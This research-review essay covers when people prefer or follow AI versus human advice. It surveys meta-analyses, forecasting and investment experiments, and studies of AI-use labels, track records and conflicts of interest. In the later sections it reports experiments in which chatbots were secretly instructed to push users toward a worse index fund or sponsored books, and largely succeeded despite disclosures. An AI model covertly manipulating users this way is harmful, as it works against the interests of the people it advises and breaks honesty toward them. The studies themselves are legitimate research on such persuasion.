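*AI Aversion or Appreciation* (Qin et al., 2025) tries to explain such findings with one framework, in which people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at a task and think the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. In a test on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people favoured AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) and humans elsewhere (d = −0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37).

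According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a group of coders, rather than the participants, rated capability and tailoring for the setting of each study. This keeps the ratings separate from participants' preferences, but a rating of cancer diagnosis in general can't reflect what a particular experiment told people about its AI's accuracy. The studies appeared between 2000 and 2022, so a coder's view of AI in the 2020s may also differ from what a participant believed in 2002. If coders share the public's attitudes, they may call AI capable in the settings where people already feel comfortable with it.

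Qin and colleagues' supplementary analyses show how well the framework holds up. After removing eight outliers, they found these averages in the four possible combinations, along with the range in which they would expect 80% of new results to fall:

| AI more capable? | Tailoring needed? | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
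| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The pattern held when the weaker studies were dropped. It also held when the settings were divided at the median ratings, although the average in the favourable combination fell to 0.20. But the prediction intervals are wide, so even where AI seems more capable and tailoring seems unnecessary, about one new result in five would probably show aversion.

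The supplement also has a test relevant to the work by Castelo and colleagues. Qin and colleagues replaced capability with thirteen coders' ratings of how much logical reasoning each of 93 decision contexts involved. These ratings did not predict where people preferred AI. Logical reasoning is not quite the same as objectivity, since counting people in a photograph is objective but takes little logic. Still, the result suggests that people care less about whether a task looks like a job for a machine than about whether they expect the machine to do it better.

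### Label, domain and period

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, compared studies by their features instead of starting from a theory. They combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). Individual results ranged so widely around this average that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. The features they examined account for some of that variation:

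| Feature of the study | Average d |
|---|---|
| Label: robot | −0.83 |
| Label: algorithm | −0.24 |
| Label: AI assistant | −0.22 |
| Domain: transport | −0.80 |
| Domain: law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Domain: investing and finance | −0.26 |
| Domain: healthcare | −0.19 |
| Domain: operations and management | −0.12 |
| Human alternative: expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative: non-expert | 0.01 |

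The figures for robots and transport are based on only 13 and 7 effect sizes, respectively. The average effect was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). In both meta-analyses, the type of task predicts preferences less well than the experiments by Castelo and colleagues suggest.

Attitudes also became less negative over time. The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 on. Emotional reactions changed most, from −0.60 to −0.17. Judgments of competence rose from −0.31 to 0.02, and behaviour from −0.32 to −0.19. People may have come to judge AI as competent as humans before they were equally willing to use it. Other experiments measure this gap between attitudes and use directly.

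The studies behind the trend didn't follow the same people over time, so part of it may reflect changes in what researchers chose to study. One reason to believe the trend is that, when Tariq and colleagues tested fictional admissions software, people judged an algorithm's errors less harshly when using algorithms was the norm. But the newest studies in the meta-analysis date from 2023 and the newest in Qin and colleagues' from 2022, so neither can show much about people who have used chatbots daily for several years.

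Zehnle and colleagues also report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. But each sign of realism makes little difference on its own. The average effect was −0.16 where participants had money at stake and −0.22 where they did not, and −0.14 where researchers observed behaviour and −0.23 where they did not. Each difference could be due to chance. The few effects from field settings averaged −0.25, slightly more aversion than in the rest.

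The two meta-analyses reached conflicting results about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least popular form of AI. The analyses drew on different collections of studies, and the conflict suggests caution about any single factor in either one.

They agree that people show more aversion when each participant judges both a human and an AI than when each judges only one. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the averages were −0.38 and −0.19, respectively. In the photograph experiments, the algorithm's advantage was also smaller when participants saw both sources. Someone who sees both may think harder about how they differ, or guess what the experimenter is testing. Getting a single forecast from an app is closer to the one-source design, while choosing between a doctor's prognosis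 and a program's is closer to the two-source design.

### The forecasting studies on their own

Most of this evidence is not about forecasts. The studies Qin and colleagues include cover job interviews, restaurant robots, news stories written by software and self-driving cars. An applicant may find it disrespectful to be interviewed by a machine, however well it predicts job performance, and so want a human interviewer. That concern does not arise with a rain forecast. Qin and colleagues include some forecasting experiments, such as those by Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues, but omit the photograph experiments and Önkal and colleagues' stock price experiment.

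In the forecasting and estimation experiments, how much people defer to an algorithm seems to depend more on which human it is compared with than on the subject of the question. Algorithms had more influence than a stranger or a crowd on questions from body weight to romantic attraction, but usually not more than an expert. The difference between experts and non-experts in Zehnle and colleagues' data fits this pattern, and 81% of their effect sizes came from comparisons with an expert. Much of the average aversion to AI may therefore come from comparing it with experts.

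Knowing that a question is about stocks is not enough to tell whether people will follow an algorithm or a human. An MIT Sloan press release (2025) lists forecasting stock trends as a task for which people readily choose AI over human experts. But in an experiment by Önkal and colleagues, people followed a financial expert more than a statistical method, and Zehnle and colleagues found mild aversion to algorithms in investing and finance.

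### Weather, sales, an election and a patient

Qin and colleagues' framework predicts which source people will prefer when one can judge capability and tailoring without looking at their choices. If the only evidence that people think AI more capable is that they follow it, the framework just restates their behaviour.

The framework implies that people will accept algorithmic weather forecasts, because everyone in a town gets the same rain, so tailoring is unnecessary, and computers have produced forecasts for decades. People do accept them, but this is weak support for the framework, because their belief that computers are good at weather probably comes from long experience of using the forecasts. The framework would be more useful for a new kind of weather forecast, such as a flood warning from an AI system that people have never used. It implies that acceptance would depend on whether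 people think the system is better than a meteorologist, and researchers could ask them that before showing them a warning.

MIT Sloan cites people's preference for AI predictions of product sales as an example of appreciation, but the framework only partly holds among professionals. Under the framework, people favour AI only when it seems more capable than a human. The managers studied by Aschauer and colleagues rated the AI and the marketing expert as equally competent, so they should have favoured the expert, but they did so only when the expert could take the blame. Capability and tailoring don't cover responsibility or a planner's habit of adjusting whatever number the software produces. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) quotes Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, as saying that the two dimensions are not the only ones that matter.

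An election result is the same for every voter, so tailoring doesn't matter and deference depends on whether people think a model forecasts better than a pundit. Opinions on that probably differ from person to person and change with whether models called the last election correctly. The closest evidence is an experiment by Logg and colleagues on forecasts of political and business events, in which online workers favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and national security professionals did not. A single rating of how capable algorithms seem at election forecasting would hide such a difference. Unless researchers collect ratings from the people concerned before they see the forecast, the framework can fit the result whether or not people defer to the model.

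The framework's strongest implication is that people will resist AI forecasts of an individual patient's recovery even when they believe the AI is more accurate. The evidence supports a weaker version. People do rate AI lower in medicine, but in the studies by Longoni and colleagues they still preferred it when they saw that it had the better record. The framework also implies that resistance should fade if patients believe the forecast takes their own circumstances into account, and the experiments with personalised care confirm this.

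People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whether the news is good or bad. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's assessment when it was reassuring, especially if they were anxious about their health. A patient might therefore doubt an AI's prediction of full recovery but believe the same system's warning of complications, even though the system is equally capable and its advice equally tailored in both cases.

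Patients must also know that advice comes from an algorithm before they resist it. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people who did not know the source rated AI-written medical answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong.

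## What people say they prefer and what they do with the advice

Asking people whether they would rather have a forecast from an algorithm or a human often gives a different picture of deference to algorithms than showing them a forecast and seeing whether they change their own. In Verdickt (2024), *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, 3,600 Americans considered imagined scenarios and preferred stock market forecasts made by humans. But when experimenters give people advice and let them revise a forecast or an investment, stated preferences tend to predict little about whose advice changes their decisions.

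### Forecasts of world events

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report two studies of geopolitical forecasting. Participants made a forecast, saw advice from a human or an algorithm, and decided whether to revise it. They also reported which kind of source they preferred. The second study added hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic input.

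People preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, which would make sense if they think of economics as a matter of numbers. In the second study, they preferred hybrid advice to either source alone, whatever the subject. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. For example, people revised their political forecasts about as much after advice from an algorithm as after advice from a human, although they had said they preferred the human. Whether they revised depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

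In three earlier studies in this line of research, the advice in every condition came from the pooled judgments of a crowd, according to *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), the registered plan for a later experiment. The label on the advice was therefore little guide to its quality, and participants were sensible to ignore it, though they had no way to know that. Anyone who had acted on their stated preference would have discarded good advice because of its name.

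People have some reason to prefer hybrid advice because, as the example at the start showed, a well-weighted mixture of two forecasts with independent errors is more accurate than either alone. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) tested a hybrid system in an eight-month competition with 1,085 users and 398 forecasting problems. Users could consult machine models before forecasting, and the system then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to more skilled forecasters and correcting for overconfidence. It was more accurate than a baseline of people without the machine models, but this comparison doesn't show whether it was also more accurate than the machine models alone.

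Mellers, Lu and McCoy, reviewing the debate that began with Meehl, suggested that people may resist a human-algorithm hybrid less than an algorithm alone, especially if the algorithm has humanlike features. Himmelstein and Budescu's participants said they preferred the hybrid, but they did not follow its advice any more closely.

### What an average weight hides

Himmelstein's registration also reports that people revised their forecasts after receiving advice only about half the time, even though revising would have improved their accuracy on average. Some of those who didn't revise may have received advice that was already close to their forecast, but many presumably missed a real improvement in accuracy.

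*AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes research in which people underused advice even after learning how good they and the adviser were. The underuse was greatest with the best advisers. One difficulty is that people accept that the adviser usually knows more than they do, but too often decide that the case at hand is an exception.

People who ignore some advice and follow the rest can have the same average weight on advice as people who move a little every time, but not the same accuracy. Suppose the errors of the person and the adviser are independent and unbiased, and the person's choice of weight has nothing to do with how wrong either of them is on that question. Then

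average squared error = (1 − m)² × P + m² × A + v × (P + A)

where m is the average weight on the advice, v is the variance of the weights around that average, P is the person's error variance and A is the adviser's. The last term is the cost of inconsistency. It is zero if the weight is always the same, and it grows as people swing between ignoring advice and adopting it.

With error spreads of 20 for a person's own forecasts and 10 for the advice, P is 400 and A is 100. Someone who always gives the advice a weight of 0.4 has an average squared error of 144 + 16 = 160, a spread of 12.6. Someone who ignores the advice half the time and gives it a weight of 0.8 otherwise has the same average weight, but the variance of 0.16 in their weights adds 0.16 × 500 = 80 to the average squared error and raises the spread to 15.5. The second person has a spread of 8.9 when they use the advice, but loses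 most of that gain by ignoring it half the time.

The assumption that people choose at random when to revise is too pessimistic if they mostly revise when their own forecast is poor. Himmelstein and Budescu's participants responded to the adviser's relative confidence, which would help them if confident advisers are more often right.

The average weight people give a forecast can also hide an effect of its source. Suppose that half of the people who see a human's forecast revise their own with a weight of 0.8, while 40% of those who see an algorithm's forecast adopt it completely, and everyone else ignores the forecast. The average weight is 0.4 in both groups, even though more people ignore the algorithm and those who use it move further. To rule this out, an experimenter has to report how many people revised as well as how far they moved.

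### Choosing the adviser first

In most judge-advisor experiments, participants don't ask for the advice and can't choose who gives it, so the experiments arguably can't reveal a preference for human advisers. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) addresses this with two geopolitical forecasting experiments in which participants had to request advice from the adviser they preferred before deciding whether and how to revise their forecast.

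When a hybrid adviser was available, people tended to choose it, as they had in surveys and earlier choice experiments. But they revised in the same way whichever adviser they picked. Himmelstein had predicted in the 2022 registration that people would revise more often and be more accurate when hybrid advice was available. The 2025 experiments found no such gain in accuracy.

These experiments help reconcile two bodies of research that had seemed to conflict. When people choose between sources or rate their expected accuracy, they often favour algorithms for quantitative questions and humans for more subjective ones. When they receive unrequested advice and revise an estimate, this preference often disappears or reverses. In the 2025 experiments, the same people showed both results within a single task. Choosing an adviser and weighing the advice are separate decisions, and a preference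 can determine the first but have little influence on the second.

Because people chose their source of advice, those who asked for hybrid advice may have differed from those who asked an algorithm, perhaps by being more open to advice in general, and this could have masked an effect of the source. However, Himmelstein's earlier studies supplied advice by default and also found no difference between sources, so the two designs compensate for each other's weaknesses fairly well.

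The 2025 experiments also charged for advice. When people had to pay, they requested advice more selectively, and the advice they requested improved their accuracy more. This is probably because paying makes people save their requests for questions they feel unsure about. Charging isn't necessarily a good policy, though, since people who decline to pay gain nothing.

People can also be poor judges of when they would benefit from advice. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomized trial of algorithmic advice on choosing prescription drug insurance. The consumers whom the researchers predicted would respond most to the advice were less likely to ask for it, so demand for the advice was a misleading guide to its influence.

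There is one substantial piece of evidence that combining an AI with a human adviser can change what people do. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a study in which researchers from HEC Paris and Goethe University Frankfurt worked with a large German savings bank. Some of the investment advice the bank gave its customers came from an AI alone, and some came from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. In HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), the researchers report that involving the banker made the advice more persuasive, which they attribute to customers feeling more comfortable with the decision.

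Several differences could explain why the hybrid mattered at the bank and not in the forecasting studies. Comfort probably matters more to customers making investment decisions than to people making a forecast about a foreign government. Customers can also complain to a banker, which may matter for the same reason that the managers studied by Aschauer and colleagues relied more on an expert who could take the blame. And because the banker could change the AI's output, the customers may have received somewhat different advice, not just advice with a different label. The forecasting studies more cleanly test whether a preference for hybrids carries over into use, but the bank's customers are more like the people a hybrid service would advise.

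### Investments with real money

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared whose financial advice people say they prefer with how they use the advice they get, in three experiments with more than 1,250 people (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, November 2026). *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), describes the procedure. Participants said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then considered investments in which they could win or lose real money, made a provisional decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested.

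In all three experiments, participants took the AI's recommendations into account about as much as the human's. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable, so the experiments don't show whether participants were right to be influenced.

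*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), gives more detail about similar experiments. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in another, 578 people played 26 rounds. Participants put an average weight of 0.43 on the advice, and this did not differ between AI and human advisers. At that weight, someone who planned to invest 20 and saw a recommendation of 40 would invest about 29. Bailey and colleagues found a similar weight, 39%, across many kinds of advice.

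The poster also shows that the preference for human advisers was mild. In the first experiment, the average was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) through 50 (indifference) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). Someone with such a slight preference isn't contradicting themselves by taking an AI's advice. When people have to choose one or the other, the same slight preference produces a clear majority for humans, which makes their later use of AI advice look more paradoxical than it is.

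People with strong preferences did give somewhat more weight to advice from the source they preferred, whether human or AI. Musso and Kappes conclude that preferences "barely matter", and that seems right for most participants. But equal average weights on human and AI advice wouldn't be enough to show this, because the effects of strong preferences in opposite directions could largely cancel out in the averages.

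Other financial experiments give varied results about which source people favour. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) tested for aversion in three paid experiments with 1,176 participants, who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. The paper's title suggests that the result was appreciation. Together with Musso and Kappes's work, this makes it hard to argue that people who say they prefer human advisers will disregard an AI's recommendation once they receive it.

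### Why the preference predicts so little

Much of the gap may come from the way researchers ask the question. Stating a preference means comparing sources, while a person who sees only one recommendation just has to decide whether to use it. Suppose one person rates human advisers 8 out of 10 and AI advisers 7, and another rates them 4 and 3. Both prefer humans by one point, but the first will probably use advice from either source and the second from neither, so their preference doesn't show how much advice they will take. Consistent with this, Musso and Kappes found that people's stated intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did, and that different factors drove preferences and advice-taking.

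A second possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. If people anchor on advice, their opinion of its source hardly matters. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, found something like this in a laboratory experiment, where advice changed participants' guesses in a paid task whatever they believed about its quality. Participants did not think better of advice, or want more of it, when it agreed with common expectations.

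Anchoring can't be the full explanation, because it should affect nearly everyone, and people in the geopolitical studies left about half of their forecasts unchanged. It also doesn't explain why they took account of the adviser's confidence, or why people in the experiments pooled by Bailey and colleagues gave more weight to advisers who sounded better. It could still explain some of the change when people do revise their forecasts, particularly in a game with 32 quick rounds, where they are unlikely to stop and think about the source each time.

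Musso and Kappes favour a different explanation. As Antipov reports it, people may dislike AI for reasons that barely affect how they judge a particular piece of advice, and their dislike of the source fades if the advice seems useful and convincing. Himmelstein and Budescu's results on distance and confidence fit this explanation, since both are features of the advice itself. But a bare number gives people very little to judge, and they can judge poorly even when they have more information.

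In a paid online experiment at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. Some participants had no adviser, and others consulted a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human financial adviser, set up to give either correct or biased recommendations. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the study had 3,700 participants and that the share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot had instructions to promote the worse one. Participants could have seen that this advice was wrong by checking it against the funds' terms, so if people judge advice by its content, many of them seem to go by how convincing it sounds.

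Surveys about AI may measure identity or a general feeling about technology more than expectations about a forecast. Someone may say they would never take advice from an AI as a way of objecting to what AI is doing to the world. National attitudes toward AI also don't always match how much people use it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes Gallup findings that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. According to Antipov, Kappes sees the same contradiction among young people, who use AI more than their elders but view it more negatively.

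The result on trust is the best support for the view that people are expressing something about themselves when they say which adviser they prefer. Distrust changed which adviser people asked for but not how much the AI's advice influenced them. This support is indirect, because measuring identity would require asking people what they meant by their answer or testing whether they answer differently in private. A simpler explanation is that comparing two sources doesn't measure willingness to use either one. That probably explains most of the gap between what people say and what they do in these experiments, while anchoring and the apparent quality of the advice determine how far people move toward it.

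### Attitudes that are warmer than behaviour

Musso and Kappes's participants acted on AI advice more readily than their preferences would suggest, but the large meta-analyses seem to point the other way. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. In the newer studies that Zehnle and colleagues collected, people's behaviour also favoured AI less than their judgments of its competence did.

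The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "attitude" and "behaviour" each cover several things. A person can easily rate an AI as competent and still prefer a human adviser, and both are attitudes. Choosing who will read a medical scan and revising a number after seeing advice are both behaviours, but very different ones. Choosing an adviser is close to stating a preference, except that the choice has consequences. It can give a different result from a measure of advice-taking, as in the research on feedback that Harvey and De Baets examined. If most of the behaviour in the meta-analyses consists of such choices, the results would show people behaving less favourably towards AI than their ratings of its competence imply, even if they weighed its advice exactly as they weigh a human's. A meta-analysis could check this by separating choices of adviser from measures of advice-taking.

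The results of one review fit this explanation less well. *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* distinguishes a bystander, who only evaluates what a human or an AI has produced, from a decision-maker, who accepts a recommendation. It finds that people making individual decisions generally prefer human advice, whereas the investment experiments found no such preference in the weight people gave the advice. Accepting a recommendation may be more like choosing an adviser than adjusting an estimate, but the finding is a reason not to generalise from geopolitical forecasts and investment games to every decision that involves advice.

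The difference between hypothetical and real judgments may also explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* cites a 2024 paper by Logg and Schlund that proposes this explanation. The financial evidence fits, since Verdickt's respondents imagined their decisions and preferred humans, while Musso and Kappes's participants had money at stake and followed human and algorithmic advice equally. But those studies also differed in whether they measured a preference or the use of advice, and the wider evidence supports the idea only weakly. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, studies with money at stake showed nearly as much aversion as studies without it.

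## What disclosing the source, the track record or an interest changes

If people's opinion of an adviser predicts so little about how they use its advice, telling them more about the adviser may change their opinion without changing their behaviour. Lawmakers and companies still often propose transparency to keep people from relying too much on AI. Transparency can mean telling people that an AI made a forecast, that a person made it with an AI's help, how accurate the source has been, or who profits if they follow it. Researchers have tested all four, though more often with arguments, purchases and investments than with forecasts.

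### That an AI produced it

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate participants judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it. Around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief can't explain the result. Among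 older participants, however, messages labeled as AI-written raised support about 3 points less than those labeled as human-written.

Readers can weigh an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that information about the author has especially little effect on how readers respond to AI-written messages because those messages are factual in style. The source label mattered more in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, where participants saw only a number.

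People now often get predictions from chatbots, where an AI label seems to have almost no effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, and the experiment ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably made little difference because 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing one.

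Labels have a larger effect on people's ratings. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which students preferred correct AI answers when they did not know the source, but leaned towards human answers once they saw labels. Lower ratings need not mean less use. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another experiment it lists, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI. That judgement is also a rating, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which is closer to deference.

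Some people prefer an AI's advice when they know it comes from an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and the researchers truthfully told those with an adviser which kind they had. The 572 participants in the final sample preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave. Advice may have had less to offer here than it would on a forecast, because a donation depends on values as much as facts. In finance, Merkle found that participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a professional.

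### That a person used an AI

A human forecaster who admits to using an AI risks losing trust in a way a chatbot doesn't. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In all 13, participants trusted people or organisations that disclosed using AI less than those that did not. Trust fell by 16% for professors, 18% for firms and 20% for designers, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*.

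Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted professionals less when those professionals disclosed using AI. Their experiments included analysts and investment funds, which come closest to professional forecasters. The penalty appeared with differently worded disclosures, with voluntary and mandatory ones, and even when participants already knew about the AI. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it remained. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, because people expect human effort from a human professional and learn from the disclosure that they did not get it. This may be why labelling a chatbot as AI has so little effect, since nobody expects human effort from a chatbot.

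Participants lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. So disclosure is better for someone who will probably get caught, but not for everyone. Suppose that disclosing AI use reduces clients' trust in an analyst by 18% and that exposure would reduce it by 30% (the second figure is only for illustration). An analyst who cares only about trust does better by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 18/30, or 60%. Schilke and Reimann think mandatory disclosure could work if employers enforce it strictly, for example with software that detects AI writing. Detecting AI in a forecast would be harder, because a number has no writing style to analyze.

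These experiments don't show whether clients would also give the analyst's forecast less weight. The evidence on use comes mainly from a different comparison in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, where bank customers followed an AI's advice more closely if a banker oversaw it. HEC Paris adds that the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. Human involvement can therefore increase an AI's influence, even though people trust a human less for involving an AI. But it doesn't always help. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which people trusted medical answers more when a doctor was the stated author, but did not rate answers significantly better when the label read "doctor assisted by AI".

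The direct test would give everyone the same forecast, describe it to some people as an analyst's own work and to others as an analyst's work with AI, and measure how far each group moved toward it. People liked Himmelstein and Budescu's hybrid adviser more but didn't follow it more closely, so the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann found may not reduce an analyst's influence much either.

### How accurate the source has been

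An accuracy figure, unlike a source label, bears directly on how much weight a forecast deserves. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested whether such a figure increases reliance on a human and an algorithm equally. Participants estimated the value of a house from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar homes, then revised their estimate after seeing one from either an estate agent or a web-based algorithm. Some also saw their adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but imperfect. Some decided whether to sell the house, and others reported its value on a loan application.

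Disclosing the accuracy rate led people deciding whether to sell to give more weight to advice from both the agent and the algorithm. Among people reporting to a lender, it still increased the weight given to the agent's advice but had much less effect for the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who may have to justify a number study the evidence more critically, so an accuracy rate below 100% reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes.

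Another possible explanation is that disclosing an accuracy rate could increase reliance on the algorithm less when people were reporting a value, because even without that rate they already relied on it more than when deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's apparent objectivity. A follow-up experiment supports them, since people with the goal of being objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than people with the goal of being accurate. Someone who uses an algorithm because a bank will see it as impartial may not care much about its error rate.

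The way an algorithm's track record is presented also affects whether people use its advice. Jonaityte (2026), reviewing research on automated financial advice, describes an experiment by You and colleagues in which a summary of an algorithm's past performance could raise trust without reducing the use of its advice. A more elaborate presentation took more effort to understand and reduced both the use of the advice and the preference for the algorithm. A company that publishes a long table of past forecasts may therefore inform its users better but lead fewer of them to rely on the algorithm.

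Many participants in *In Praise of Computation* did not respond to facts about the algorithm, but about half had favoured it from the start and so could not switch to it. Others may have come to think better of the algorithm, but not enough to switch. Some people do resist algorithms, though, and 39% of the students studied by Filiz and colleagues chose humans they knew to be less accurate.

People also need to know their own accuracy, because the best weight for an algorithm's forecast depends on their errors as well as the algorithm's. Someone who knows the accuracy of a much better algorithm but believes their own forecasts are just as good will give the two equal weight, and may do worse than if they had copied the algorithm. Publishing typical users' record beside the algorithm's would help, but would probably solve only part of the problem, since the Milano-Bicocca research found that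 people underuse better advisers even when they know both records. Showing the system's reasoning is no substitute for a record. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that seeing the reasoning made 752 participants agree with an AI more and use less of what only they knew.

### Who profits from the advice

An accurate adviser may still give bad advice if it has a reason to. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used an experiment with index funds to test whether people allow for this. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors, and the others played advisers or banks.

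Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then saw the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B took 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units per period, the payout is proportional to

provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

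Index growth multiplies the payouts from both providers by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is better. Provider A is better for investments up to 66 units and B from 67. Before growth, an investor who puts in 45 units gets 39.1 from A and 37.8 from B.

Most advised investors chatted with a bot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which knew the fees and the amount invested. The researchers instructed it to promote one provider, chosen at random, and did not tell investors so. In one version the bot was a neutral AI adviser. In another it belonged to the investor's bank. A participant playing the bank earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted provider, and investors read that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. A further group chatted with other participants, who acted as advisers and earned commissions on the same terms, which investors also knew. The table shows how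 many investors picked the better provider:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better provider. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell, and disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference to the fall. It was 0.8 percentage points smaller with the bank's version than with the neutral one, with a standard error of 4 points, so the disclosure could have protected up to about 9 investors in 100, or none. The researchers ran the treatments on different days, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version, but adjusting for differences between the groups did not change the conclusion.

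Averaged across the two columns, investors with an adviser chose correctly 61 to 64% of the time, about as often as those without one. The chatbot's recommendation was right half the time by design, and people followed it strongly whether it was right or wrong.

The disclosure didn't tell investors the size of the bonus or which provider would trigger it. Investors also had little reason to be careful, because at the index's expected growth, choosing the worse provider cost them less than 9 pence on average, in a session that paid £4.46. People might check fees more closely when choosing a fund for their own savings, although real fees are also harder to compare.

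A more specific disclosure did not clearly help either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, after secretly designating a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them to. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance.

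The label and warning did help people notice the promotions. Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately participants identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias, and the average rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. But people can spot a promotion and still be swayed by it. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so someone who saw the label and liked the book anyway made no mistake, unlike someone who chose the worse fund.

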